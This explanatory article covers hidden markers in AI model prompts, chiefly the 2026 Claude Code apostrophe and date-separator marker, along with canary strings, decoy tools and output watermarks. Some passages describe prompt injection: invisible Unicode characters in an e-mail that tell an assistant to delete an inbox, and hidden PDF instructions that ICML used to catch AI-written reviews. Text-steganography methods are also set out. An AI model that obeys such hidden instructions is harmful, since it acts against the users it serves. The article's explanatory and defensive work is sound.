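# Hidden markers that AI providers put in model prompts, and the case for disclosing them

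## What a hidden marker in a prompt is

A hidden marker in a prompt is a signal that an AI company writes into the text a language model receives, which the user does not know about and is unlikely to notice. The signal can be an apostrophe with an unusual character code, a date with slashes instead of hyphens, or a string of random letters. Companies mostly want these markers so they can catch people who resell access to a model, copy its behaviour or leak its instructions. In one well-documented case, Thereallo (2026) found in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, varied the punctuation of the sentence that gives the model the date. People disagree about whether companies should tell users about such markers, and in how much detail.

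### The text a model receives

A language model answers a request using the text it receives, called the context. The user's own words are often a small part of it. The context begins with the system prompt, the instructions that the company running the product has written for the model. That company is called the deployer and is often also the model's developer. The context also includes descriptions of the tools the model may use, details such as the date and operating system, the conversation so far, and the user's latest message.

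OpenAI publishes the code of Codex, its programming agent, so outsiders can see how it assembles a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that users never write the model's prompt word for word. The Codex program on the user's computer collects the standing instructions and a list of tools. It then adds a message about which folders the model may change, any preferences the user has saved, a message that names the working folder and the command shell, and finally the user's request. The program sends all of this to OpenAI's server, which puts the parts in order and adds its own system message. Each part has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. The message about the working folder has the role "user", although the user did not type it.

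Both the program and the server can therefore alter the text, and the program can directly read facts about the user's machine. Developers who build products on a model are in a similar position to ordinary users. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, when a developer's request includes tools, the company's interface builds a special system prompt from the tool definitions, the settings and any system prompt the developer supplied.

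Anthropic's *Explore the context window* gives representative sizes for a Claude Code session in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The system prompt takes 4,200 tokens, the notes on the user's project take 1,800, and smaller items bring the total to about 7,850 before the user types anything. The user's request in the example, to fix a login bug, adds 45. Anthropic labels all the start-up text "invisible in your terminal" (the terminal is the text window where the program runs). Later items may appear there as a single line. For example, the user sees a line saying that the model has opened a file, while 2,400 tokens of the file's content go only to the model.

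Much of this unseen text is the user's own, such as project notes and saved preferences, which are files that anyone can open in an editor. Anthropic also provides a command that breaks the context down by category and lists which of these files were loaded, but its output is not detailed enough to show a changed apostrophe.

The system prompt is harder to inspect. Anthropic's *System prompts* page gives one version of the core prompt for its chat products. Anthropic uses this version in some chats with web search turned off, and states that other chats use versions it does not publish. The programmer Simon Willison, who compares the published prompts from release to release, points out in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026) that Anthropic leaves out the prompt for Claude Code. When he asked the model about a tool that the published prompt never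 mentions, its reply described further blocks of instructions for memory, search and files, which enter the context when those features are on. This is only the model's own account, but it fits Anthropic's statement about unpublished versions.

Willison also found that the published prompt contains a placeholder that software replaces with the current date and time. Readers cannot tell from the template which characters the software will insert.

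### How text carries hidden data

Steganography is hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. Text leaves room for this because computers store characters as numbers, while people read them by their shapes. In a technical report, two international standards bodies distinguish a character, which is the information, from a glyph, which is the shape on the page, and say that people tend to treat the two as one (ISO/IEC 1998). Unicode, the standard behind nearly all modern text, gives each character a number, conventionally written in base 16 after "U+". A font then supplies the shape, and it may give two different numbers the same one. For example, the Latin letter *a* is U+0061, and the Cyrillic letter that looks just like it is U+0430.

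A character that looks like another but has a different number is a homoglyph. Unicode's official list of look-alikes covers about 6,565 characters, by the count of paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. The apostrophe has several:

| Character | Unicode number | Name | Stored bytes (UTF-8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ' | U+0027 | Apostrophe | 27 |
| ’ | U+2019 | Right single quotation mark | E2 80 99 |
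| ʼ | U+02BC | Modifier letter apostrophe | CA BC |
| ʹ | U+02B9 | Modifier letter prime | CA B9 |

Keyboards produce U+0027, and word processors often turn it into U+2019. The reference page *Modifier letter Apostrophe* lists the other two among Unicode's "spacing modifier letters", which linguists use in transcription. Unicode recommended U+02BC for English possessives until 1999, when it switched to U+2019 to match common practice. Ordinary English text already uses apostrophes inconsistently, so an odd one does not attract much attention.

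*Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Unicode Consortium, 2025) notes that machines can easily tell any two sequences of characters apart, while people may find it very hard. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* demonstrates this with a file that the linguist Mark Liberman posted in October 2024. In his browser, the file looked like an empty pair of square brackets. When he ran a script that prints the number of every character, it listed twelve more inside the brackets, which spelled the blog's name in characters designed to have no visible shape. How well such characters are hidden depends on the software that displays them. Some of his readers saw a row of accented letters and boxes because their browsers had guessed the wrong encoding for the file.

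A writer who can choose among k variants at each of n places in a text can produce kⁿ different versions of it. One bit distinguishes two cases, so the choice of version can encode log₂(kⁿ) = n × log₂(k) bits of data. *Two high capacity text steganography schemes based on color coding* (2020) gives the same derivation, with letter colours as the variants.

Suppose the secretary of a choir e-mails a rehearsal notice to 32 members and suspects that one of them passes such notices to a rival choir. The notice contains five apostrophes, and the secretary gives each member's copy a different pattern of straight ones, which stand for 0, and curly ones, which stand for 1. Five places with two variants each hold 5 × log₂(2) = 5 bits, exactly enough for 32 copies. If a copy with the pattern curly, straight, straight, curly, curly turns up at the rival choir, the secretary reads 10011, which is 19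 in decimal, and looks up member 19 on a list numbered from 0 to 31. With all four apostrophes from the table, the notice would hold 5 × log₂(4) = 10 bits, enough to tell 1,024 members apart. The bits also add up when places have different numbers of variants, so a date that the secretary can write in two ways adds one more bit.

*No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (Nemecek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much hidden data real prose can carry in 40 language varieties. English can carry at most 7.09 bits per character on average, if the writer uses every substitute in Unicode's tables and can also insert one of four invisible characters between each pair of characters. Khmer, whose letters have few look-alikes, can carry at most 2.14. Substitution accounts for 4.78 of the English bits, but that falls to 1.42 if the writer uses only characters that Unicode considers suitable for names and other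 identifiers.

A marker needs very little of this capacity. One bit is enough to record whether a request came through a reseller. Nemecek and colleagues also assume that the detector has the original text, because a homoglyph does not show which character it replaced. A deployer meets this requirement because it wrote the original.

### Three kinds of marker

A hidden marker is a signal someone places in a model's context for a reader other than the user, in a form the user has not heard about and is unlikely to notice. It can be a homoglyph, a format variant or a canary string.

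A homoglyph marker replaces a letter, punctuation mark or space with a look-alike character. People are unlikely to find it without software that prints character numbers. *Innamark* (2025) reviews an earlier scheme by Rizzo and colleagues in which a letter holds one bit, depending on whether it is swapped, and a space holds three bits, because it can be any of eight kinds of space. Invisible characters such as the zero-width space (U+200B) work in nearly the same way, but the bit depends on whether the character is present.

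Format variants are different ways of writing the same thing, such as 2026-06-30 and 2026/06/30. A reader can see the slashes but has no reason to suspect that the choice carries a meaning. The order of a list can also carry information. Three tools can be listed in six orders, which is enough to encode about 2.6 bits. Such variation also arises by accident. Bolin mentions a bug that at first made Codex list some of its tools in an inconsistent order, and an outsider comparing two requests could easily have mistaken the difference for a signal. To establish that a format variant is a marker, an investigator has to find the rule that selects it.

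A canary string is a unique string that someone plants in a text so that its appearance elsewhere shows copying or a leak. A string of 32 random hexadecimal digits holds 32 × log₂(16) = 128 bits, too many for anyone to produce the same string by chance. It doesn't have to pass for normal prose, because it can sit in a part of the context that users never see or resemble the identification codes common in software.

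The kinds can also be combined. Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, designed decoy documents that use look-alike letters and spaces as a canary string. An organisation scatters these documents, each with its own hidden identifier, among its files. If a thief or a careless employee uploads one to a participating AI service, a filter there recognises the identifier before the model processes the text.

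### Output watermarks and prompt injection

The most familiar hidden signals in AI text are probably output watermarks, which are embedded in what a model writes. Some bias the model's choice of words as it generates, so that a detector can later find a statistical pattern. Others, as Nemecek and colleagues describe, alter the finished text with the same homoglyphs and invisible characters that can mark a prompt. An output watermark helps establish whether a model produced a given text, whereas a marker in the context carries information about the request, such as who sent it or by what route. Raz and colleagues therefore call marking inputs the inverse problem.

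A provider can disclose that its models' output carries a watermark even if users cannot see the watermark itself. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic commits to putting machine-readable marks in the output of Claude models that it launches in the European Union from 2 August 2026. According to United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof*, these marks are a watermark in the text and signed metadata attached to files.

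People also mistake other things for watermarks. In April 2025 the education company Rumi reported that two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, left narrow no-break spaces (U+202F) in their longer answers. Nemecek and colleagues recount that people took these characters for a hidden watermark, and that OpenAI said they were a side effect of training.

Prompt injection also hides text in the context, to make the model do something. *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes an e-mail that looks harmless on screen but contains, in invisible characters, an instruction to delete the recipient's inbox. An assistant asked to summarise the e-mail may carry out the instruction. This attack depends on the model understanding the hidden text. The model also receives a covert marker, but the marker is meant for a person or program at the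 company and works even if the model ignores it.

### How to compare markers

Hidden signals differ in who inserts them, who reads them, what they reveal and about whom, and who has been told about them.

| Signal | Who inserts it | Who reads it | What it reveals | Who has been told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert marker in the context | The deployer | The deployer or the model's provider | Something about the user or the route of the request | Nobody outside the company |
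| Decoy documents of Raz and colleagues | The organisation that owns the files | A filter at the AI service | That someone uploaded a particular document | The AI services that take part |
| Output watermark in Claude's text | Anthropic | Whoever runs the detector | That Claude produced the text | The public |
| Hidden order in an e-mail | An attacker | The model | Nothing, since it is meant to cause an action | Nobody |

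Much of a model's context does not appear on screen, so a signal's absence from the screen is a poor test of whether it is covert. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI changed Codex to put the user's date and time zone into the context (*feat: add local date/timezone to turn environment context*, 2026). These may not appear on screen, but they are in fields named "current_date" and "timezone", with readable values such as "America/Los_Angeles", and anyone can look up the code that writes them. A program could instead convey a fact about the user's time zone through the choice between hyphens and slashes, with no field name or value to read.

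The number of bits in a marker is also a poor guide to how much it matters to the person it describes, because that depends on what the company does with the information. One bit can record whether a computer's clock is set to Chinese time, or whether a request came from a competitor's network.

A company can disclose a marker to two degrees. Disclosure of existence means telling users that it uses a marker, why, and on what data, while keeping the encoding secret. Disclosure of detail means also publishing the encoding and the lists or rules that trigger the marker.

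## The marker found in Claude Code in 2026

From April 2026 until about the start of July, Claude Code could alter the line in the model's context that gives the date, depending on where the user had told the program to send requests. The line normally reads "Today's date is 2026-06-30," but the program could replace the apostrophe with a look-alike and the hyphens with slashes. Thereallo, a web developer checking the program for privacy problems, worked out the rules from version 2.1.196. That copy carried Anthropic's digital signature, dated 29 June 2026, which is good evidence that the code was Anthropic's and that nobody had tampered with it.

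### How the program chose the punctuation

Claude Code runs on the user's computer and by default sends its requests to api.anthropic.com. A user or an employer can send them elsewhere by changing the ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL setting. The new address, called a custom endpoint, may belong to a company gateway that controls spending and keeps records, a router that chooses among several models, or a reseller. *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did*, by the security company Penligent, points out that Anthropic documents this setting and presents gateways as normal for large organisations. Using a gateway is therefore not a sign of abuse.

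Before writing the date line, the program looked at this setting. If the setting was empty or named api.anthropic.com, the program wrote the ordinary line. Otherwise it made three checks. It looked at whether the computer's time zone was Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi, the two settings for mainland China. It compared the hostname, which is the part of the address that names the server, with a built-in list of domains. It also searched the hostname for keywords associated with Chinese AI companies. The two hostname checks decided the apostrophe, and the time zone decided the date separator:

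| Hostname matches a listed domain | Hostname contains a keyword | Apostrophe | Line in other time zones | Line in Shanghai or Urumqi time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | U+0027 | Today's date is 2026-06-30. | Today's date is 2026/06/30. |
| Yes | No | U+2019 | Today’s date is 2026-06-30. | Today’s date is 2026/06/30. |
| No | Yes | U+02BC | Todayʼs date is 2026-06-30. | Todayʼs date is 2026/06/30. |
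| Yes | Yes | U+02B9 | Todayʹs date is 2026-06-30. | Todayʹs date is 2026/06/30. |

Four possible apostrophes and two possible separators give 4 × 2 = 8 versions of the line, which can encode log₂(8) = 3 bits. The first version is the ordinary line, so Anthropic could not have used this line alone to distinguish a direct request from one that came through an unlisted gateway outside China.

*Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers* (Schmalbach, 2026) counts 147 entries in the domain list. The first is "cn", China's national domain. A hostname matched if it was identical to an entry or ended in a dot followed by the entry, so "cn" covered every hostname ending in .cn. Many other entries belong to large Chinese companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance. Others, including claude-opus.top and openclaude.me, have names that suggest they relay or resell access to Claude.

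The 11 keywords are deepseek, moonshot, minimax, xaminim (minimax backwards), zhipu, bigmodel, baichuan, stepfun, 01ai, dashscope and volces. The keyword test was looser than the domain test because a keyword could appear anywhere in the hostname. A made-up address like studio2001ai.example.org would have matched because it contains "01ai". Some addresses met both tests. For example, moonshot.ai is on the domain list and contains a keyword, so it produced the fourth apostrophe.

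Anthropic disguised both lists before storing them. It combined the number of each character with 91 using XOR, which compares two binary numbers digit by digit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. The domain list, for example, begins with "cn" and a comma. The letter *c* has the number 99, or 01100011 in binary, and 91 is 01011011, so the result is 00111000, or 56, which is the number of the character "8". In the same way, *n* becomes "5" and the comma becomes "w". Base64, a common way to write any data in plain letters and digits, then turns "85w" into "ODV3". To read the list, the program undoes the base64 and applies XOR with 91 again, which restores the original letters. Anyone who finds the number 91 in the program can do the same, so the disguise does little more than keep the company names out of a simple text search.

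### Four worked cases

The following users and addresses are invented, and the date in each case is 30 June 2026.

A software company in Shanghai runs a gateway at ai.example.cn. Its programmers have set Claude Code to use the gateway, so the program goes on to the three checks. The hostname ends in .cn, which matches the domain list, and contains none of the keywords, so the program picks U+2019 as the apostrophe. The computers are set to Shanghai time, so it also replaces the hyphens in the date with slashes, and the model receives "Today’s date is 2026/06/30."

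A university group in Berlin compares Claude with DeepSeek's models and has named its gateway deepseek-test.example.org. The domain list has no entry for this address, but the hostname contains "deepseek", so the program uses U+02BC as the apostrophe. Because the time zone is Berlin's, the date keeps its hyphens, and the line reads "Todayʼs date is 2026-06-30." This happens even if nobody in the group has any connection with China. Schmalbach obtained the same line by running the function separately with the address api.deepseek.com and Berlin time.

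A bank in New York uses a gateway at gateway.example.com. The program makes all three checks because this is a custom endpoint, but none succeeds. It therefore writes an apostrophe (U+0027) and hyphens, so the line is identical to the one the bank would get without a gateway.

An employee of the bank then takes a laptop to Shanghai, where it switches to local time. The gateway is the same, so the apostrophe is still U+0027, but the time zone check now succeeds and the model receives "Today's date is 2026/06/30." If the employee had gone to Hong Kong, the line would not have changed, because the program tested for only two time zones and Hong Kong has its own.

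Several accounts of the marker overstated its reach. The title of NoCode.tech's *Claude Code Hid Invisible Watermarks in Every Prompt for 3 Months* is wrong, since anyone who connected directly to Anthropic got the ordinary line. Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained* is more careful but describes the program as adding the signal whenever a user pointed it at a non-Anthropic endpoint. As the New York case shows, a custom endpoint triggered the checks but did not necessarily change the line.

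Other reports described the people affected as Chinese users. Ars Technica's *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026) referred to a tracker that monitored Claude Code users in China. However, a user in Shanghai with the normal endpoint was unaffected, while the group in Berlin would have had its requests marked. Many reports also used the word "proxy", which probably added to the confusion because it can mean either a custom endpoint or a tool that disguises where an internet connection comes from, such as a virtual private network (VPN). Schmalbach found that the function did not look up the computer's public internet address or check for a running VPN, so using a VPN with Anthropic's normal endpoint did not trigger the marker.

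### Why Anthropic may have used the prompt

Anthropic has not explained why it put the signal in the prompt. The most likely reason is that a relay passes the prompt on unchanged, but this is an inference from how such requests travel.

A request to a model has headers, which are labelled lines for the software that handles it, and a body, which holds the context. A gateway or reseller receives both and sends a new request to Anthropic. Anthropic's *LLM gateway protocol*, a guide for people who run gateways, requires them to forward only two or three of the headers, but it asks them to forward the system prompt unchanged. Resellers do not have to follow the guide, but they have a practical reason to, because Anthropic warns that some features fail when a gateway rewrites the context. A signal in the system prompt would therefore probably reach Anthropic, while one in a header could be lost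 along the way.

Telemetry, the data a program reports to its maker about its own use, has a similar weakness. Thereallo had suggested that Anthropic could use an openly documented telemetry field. One reader discussing the article on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, objected that a dishonest gateway could easily delete such a field or change it to look like normal traffic. Telemetry may also travel separately from the request, in which case Anthropic would have to match the two. A marked date line arrives inside the request, together with the credentials of the account paying for it, which is a considerable advantage for a company trying to find out which accounts belong to resellers.

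Hiding the signal in the choice of punctuation would have let it pass through a relay without the operator noticing. Claude Code also places a short attribution block at the start of the system prompt, containing the program's version and a fingerprint derived from the conversation. Anthropic now documents this block and provides a setting that removes it from most requests. When the block arrives unchanged, Anthropic's server removes it before the model processes the text. A relay operator who knows about the block can delete it, but one who saw only an ordinary sentence about the date had no reason to change it.

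Anthropic could learn something from the marker only if the relay eventually passed the request to Claude. This puzzled some readers on Hacker News, because when a programmer uses Claude Code with one of DeepSeek's own models, the marked line goes to DeepSeek and never reaches Anthropic. Others suggested that an AI laboratory might run its own relay, record what passed through it as training material and forward the requests to Claude. The hostname would then probably contain the laboratory's name, and the marked line would reach Anthropic. This would explain the keywords, but it is a guess about how the laboratories work. Schmalbach captured no live traffic and did not establish which endpoints forwarded the marker.

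### From the March experiment to the removal

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) names all three companies, and their names are also among the 11 keywords. According to Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, the marker began as an experiment in March.

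Version 2.1.91, the first public version known to contain the marker, came out on 2 April, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*. Schmalbach compared it with version 2.1.90, which inserted the date directly into the sentence. Version 2.1.91 instead called a function that first read the endpoint setting. Anthropic did not mention the change in the release notes, and it has not explained the gap between March and 2 April. It may have tested the marker internally first, or Shihipar may have been referring to when the work began.

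The marker then went unreported for almost three months, until a Reddit user called LegitMichel777 exposed it. According to the Taiwanese technology site KOCPC, which cites Cybernews, the user had noticed that version 2.1.196 switched off a feature called Remote Control when a proxy was in use, and found the marker's code while taking the program apart to investigate. The user's post on Reddit's forum for Claude users called the marker "spyware" and, as KOCPC summarises it, described both the time zone check and the hostname check.

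Thereallo's article followed on 30 June with the reconstructed code. The endpoint setting on Thereallo's own computer was empty, so the program there would have written the ordinary line. The evidence was the code, which other people could check. Agentpedia reports that the security researcher Adnane Khan found the same behaviour in versions 2.1.193, 2.1.195 and 2.1.196. Someone also filed a complaint in Claude Code's public issue tracker. An automatic tool shortens the names in the code whenever Anthropic builds the program, so the function that writes the date line has different names in different copies. Schmalbach found the same structure under the new names.

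Shihipar replied on X that the marker was "an experiment we launched in March", as quoted by The Decoder, meant to prevent account abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. Shihipar wrote that the team had since introduced stronger measures and had been meaning to remove this one for a while. The team had already approved the code change, and Shihipar expected the marker to be "fully rolled back in tomorrow's release". This is the fullest explanation anyone at Anthropic has given publicly. Both The Decoder and Belanger quote Shihipar's statement, although Agentpedia calls the March experiment unverified and states that no source has quoted Anthropic using those words.

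Sources disagree about which release removed the marker. Agentpedia credits version 2.1.197. China's industry ministry seems to have reached the same view, since the security warning that its vulnerability database issued on 8 July covers versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196, according to Reuters. The dates point to 2.1.198 instead:

| Version | Package published | Release announced on GitHub |
|---|---|---|
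| 2.1.197 | 29 June, 19:16 UTC | 30 June |
| 2.1.198 | 1 July, 06:17 UTC | 1 July |

The package times come from Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.197* (2026) and *Claude Code 2.1.198* (2026). If these are right, Anthropic had finished 2.1.197 the day before Thereallo's article appeared, so that version is very unlikely to have included a change that Shihipar still expected "tomorrow". Penligent also understood Shihipar to mean a release on 1 July. Anthropic therefore most probably removed the marker in version 2.1.198, on 1 July 2026. Shihipar's word "fully" leaves open the possibility of a partial removal in 2.1.197, which a comparison of the two packages would confirm or rule out.

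Anthropic's release notes mention neither the marker's addition nor its removal. The only item in *v2.1.197* is a new default model. *v2.1.198* lists 33 changes, including one to how double-clicking selects a web address, but does not mention the marker.

### What the evidence supports

The word "backdoor" spread quickly after the discovery, along with unverified claims. Penligent sorted many of these claims by the evidence for them, and the table below uses a similar method.

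| Claim | Standing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2.1.196 chose the punctuation of the date line from the endpoint and the time zone | Confirmed | Thereallo's published code, which Schmalbach reproduced |
| The code was absent from 2.1.90 and present in 2.1.91 | Confirmed | Schmalbach's comparison of the two versions |
| Anthropic meant the marker to catch resellers and distillation | Confirmed as Anthropic's explanation | Shihipar's statement |
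| Anthropic's servers read the marker | Inferred | The design makes little sense otherwise, but no server code or logs are public |
| Anthropic used the prompt so that the signal would pass through relays | Inferred | Anthropic's rules for gateways |
| Version 2.1.198 removed the marker | Inferred | Release dates and Shihipar's statement |
| Anthropic blocked accounts because of the marker | Unsupported | No published case |
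| The marker identified a particular person or computer | Unsupported | It had only eight states |
| The marker copied files, stole passwords or let someone control the computer | Unsupported | Nothing in the published code does this |
| Every prompt carried a marker | False | The code left direct connections alone |

Shihipar's explanation fits the lists' mix of AI laboratories and apparent resellers. It fits less well with entries such as "cn", which covers every organisation with a Chinese web address, whether or not it resells or distils anything. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, so it may also have wanted to know about ordinary use from there, though Shihipar did not give this as a purpose.

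A backdoor is usually a hidden way around a system's access controls, such as a secret password or a concealed means of sending commands. Penligent found no such bypass in the marker, which sent a classification outwards. Schmalbach preferred the term "covert route fingerprinting", and thought the Reddit post described the mechanism correctly but was too broad in calling it spyware.

Reuters reported that the Chinese warning alleged the mechanism could send users' location and "identity-related identifiers" to remote servers. The claim about location has some basis, because the time zone is a rough indication of it. The claim about identifiers does not fit the marker, which was the same for everyone in the same category. However, the code that Thereallo published shows that Claude Code could also put the user's e-mail address in the context, in readable text near the date. If a request contained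 both the marker and the address, Anthropic could have linked the category to a person. It could perhaps also have done so through the account that sent the request.

It is also unclear whether the DISABLE_TELEMETRY setting, which stops Claude Code from reporting operational data to Anthropic, disabled the marker. Penligent found nothing about this in the public documentation. The functions that Thereallo published do not check the setting, which suggests that it did not disable the marker. A company that had turned telemetry off and sent its requests through its own gateway could still have had them marked.

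The largest gap in the evidence is what Anthropic's servers did with marked requests. Code on a user's computer shows only what the program wrote into a request. Anthropic may have counted marked requests or used them to choose accounts for closer inspection. It may also have recorded only some of the three bits. Penligent notes that Anthropic has not published a technical report explaining what its servers did.

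On 9 July, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026) reported Anthropic's position that users in China had never been authorised to use Claude Code. A day later, *China Calls Claude Code a Security Risk Amid Deepening Anthropic-Alibaba Dispute* (McCann, 2026) reported that Anthropic considered the function an anti-abuse experiment and rejected the word "backdoor". Neither report describes how Anthropic processed the signal, how long it kept the results, or whether it deleted them when it removed the code.

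## Canary strings, decoy tools and other hidden signals

Organisations also hide signals in text for reasons other than catching resellers. Some want to show that a rival copied their work, or to find out who leaked it. Others want to keep test questions out of training data, or to catch people who use AI against the rules. These organisations differ a good deal in how much they tell the people affected.

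### Decoy tools in Claude Code

On 30 March 2026, three days before the first public version with the date-line marker, Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code. *Inside Claude Code* reports that version 2.1.88 included a file for translating the scrambled program back into readable form, which exposed over 512,000 lines. Anthropic confirmed the leak and blamed human error in packaging the release, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), so there is little doubt that the code is genuine.

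Claude Code included a defence against distillation. Kim (2026), a developer who read the code on 31 March, found that the program could add a field named "anti_distillation", with the value "fake_tools", to its requests. According to Kim, this field made Anthropic's server add definitions of non-existent tools to the system prompt. Anyone who recorded the traffic to train a competing model would collect false examples along with the real ones.

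The program sent the field only if four conditions held: Anthropic had built that copy with the feature included, the user was running the ordinary terminal version, the request was going to Anthropic's own service, and a switch that Anthropic controls remotely was on. *The Real Cost of AI Engineering* (2026) reproduces the code, in which the remote switch is off by default. The source code does not reveal whether Anthropic had turned it on. The leak therefore shows that Anthropic wrote the code to request decoy tools, but not that any user's session ever included them.

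It is also unclear what the server would have done with the field, because the leak covered only the program on the user's computer. Kim describes decoy definitions in the system prompt, while *The Real Cost of AI Engineering* describes fake tool calls in the model's responses. Someone recording traffic on the user's side sees the request as it leaves and the response as it returns, so the recording would show no sign of definitions that the server added in between unless they changed the response. Fake tool calls would appear in the recording, but they would also reach paying users, whose copy of Claude Code could not carry them out.

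*DistillGuard* (2026) tests a harsher defence, which replaces 5, 15 or 30 per cent of a model's correct answers with plausible wrong ones. It has the same drawback, since legitimate users get proportionally worse answers. In February 2026 Anthropic promised safeguards against distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers", so it probably planned something subtler than visible false calls.

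That February announcement described safeguards in the product, the interface and the model, but did not mention decoy tools, which users learned of from the leak. Kim thought a serious copier could find a way round them after about an hour with the source, for example by running a relay that deletes the field before the request reaches Anthropic. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. That figure covers the newer methods together, so it does not measure how well the decoys worked.

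The leaked code also contained a check on whether a request came from the real Claude Code. The attribution block at the start of the system prompt had a field called "cch", which the program first filled with five zeros. Kim found that a lower-level part of the program then replaced the zeros with a value computed for that request, which Anthropic's server could verify. Another program posing as Claude Code would not normally produce the right value. The field was readable, but its purpose was hard to guess. minzique points out in *How Claude Code actually works* that the block is labeled a billing header, although it is ordinary text in the prompt.

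### The apostrophes at Genius

The lyrics site Genius was hiding signals in apostrophes a decade before Claude Code. From around 2016, according to OSnews, it mixed straight and curly apostrophes in the lyrics of some songs, in the same sequence each time. The sequence spelled "Red Handed" in Morse code. Genius said it found more than 100 songs on Google whose lyrics came from its site.

The two words take 22 dots and dashes in Morse code, with the dashes in positions 2, 5, 13, 14, 16 and 20. A song therefore needs at least 22 apostrophes to hold the whole message. If an unrelated transcriber chose each apostrophe at random, the chance of producing the same pattern would be 1 in 2²², or about 1 in 4.2 million. The real chance is probably smaller, because most software uses only one kind of apostrophe.

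Because the pattern was the same in every song, it could show that lyrics had come from Genius, but not who had taken them or by what route. Genius sued Google in 2019 for $50 million. Exclaim!'s *Genius denied Supreme Court appeal in Google lawsuit* reports that Google denied the accusation and argued that it had licensed its lyrics. A licence does not explain the apostrophes, but another supplier could have got the lyrics from Genius and passed them to Google.

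Genius had persuasive evidence of copying, but the courts decided the case on other grounds. Genius transcribes lyrics but does not own the copyright in them, so it had sued for breach of contract and unfair competition. JURIST's *Federal appeals court rules in favor of Google* (2022) explains that an appeals court upheld the dismissal of these claims in March 2022 because federal copyright law overrides them. Bloomberg's *Google’s Escape From Genius Lyrics Copying Suit Affirmed* (2022) reports that the court found nothing in Genius's accusations to distinguish them from a copyright claim. The journalist Brittain reports that Genius told the Supreme Court the ruling would give companies like Google a free pass to take content. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2023.

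### Tracing a leak to one copy

Genius only needed to know whether a text was its own. A company with a leak usually also wants to know where it came from, so it has to make each copy different.

A deployer that wants to know when its system prompt leaks, for example because users persuade the model to recite it, can put a canary string of 32 random hexadecimal digits in the prompt and search for the string online. A string that long will not turn up elsewhere by chance, so a match shows that the text came from the prompt.

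If every user's prompt contains the same string, a match does not show who obtained it. If the deployer generates a new string for each account and keeps a list, it can use a match to identify the customer, even though the string looks much the same.

A careful leaker will delete a string of random digits, so the deployer may prefer to vary the punctuation or wording. These allow few variations, so chance matches become a problem. In the choir example, the 32 members use up all 32 patterns of five apostrophes, so any notice with five apostrophes matches somebody's copy. If the leaker retypes the notice with straight apostrophes throughout, its pattern is 00000, which is member 0's, and the secretary will blame member 0.

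The secretary can avoid most such mistakes by having many more possible patterns than members. If there are m copies and n places with two variants each, a random pattern matches one of the copies with probability m/2ⁿ. For 32 members and 25 places, this is about one in a million. The secretary should also avoid giving anyone the all-straight or all-curly pattern, since ordinary software produces both. Even a reliable match identifies a copy rather than a person, because somebody else may have read member 19's e-mail.

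Security engineers use a related device called a honeytoken, a fake password or key that reveals an intruder who tries to use it. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), AI agents plan honeytokens and decoy pages for a website before any attack. The system generates new fake values for each run and checks that every decoy address gives a "not found" error on the real site, so ordinary visitors are unlikely to have a reason to go there. When a visitor uses a honeytoken, the system sends all that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the site.

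### Canary strings in public tests

The designers of AI benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models, use canary strings openly. A benchmark score means little if the model saw the questions during training, so BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, has its own hexadecimal string. The string was meant to go into the tasks and into discussions of them so that developers could filter these documents out of training data. *Reasons to care about canary strings* explains that many later benchmarks used longer strings containing the BIG-bench string, so a filter for the original would catch them too.

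Anyone can read the string, which carries no information about a user and does nothing unless developers choose to filter for it. *Reasons to care about canary strings* considers it unclear whether the method has worked, because several models have reproduced the string, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, more recently, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

A model could not produce the string by chance, so these models almost certainly trained on text that contained it. They may not have trained on the test questions, because the string also appears in blog posts about AI evaluation. A developer might find and remove the questions but keep an article that only quotes the string. A model's ability to reproduce the string is therefore good evidence that its developer did not filter out every document containing it, and weaker evidence that the model trained on the test questions.

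### Hidden instructions for reviewers

Two machine-learning conferences have used hidden text, a form of prompt injection, to catch reviewers who let a language model write their reviews.

At ICML 2026, some reviewers were not allowed to use language models, while others could use them to understand papers and polish their reviews. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how the organisers enforced the ban. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then added an instruction to the paper's PDF that human readers couldn't see, telling a model to include both phrases in its review. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models did so more than 80 per cent of the time.

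Drawing the phrases at random protects honest reviewers from false matches. The dictionary contains about 14.4 billion possible pairs (170,000 × 169,999 / 2). If a reviewer who used no AI happened to write five of the phrases, these would make 10 pairs, and the chance that one of them was the pair for that paper would be about 1 in 1.4 billion. If all of the roughly 80,000 reviews were like this, the chance of even one false match would be about 1 in 18,000. The organisers put the chance at 1 in 10,000 for all the reviews under the ban. A person also checked every match, in case the reviewer was only pointing out the hidden text.

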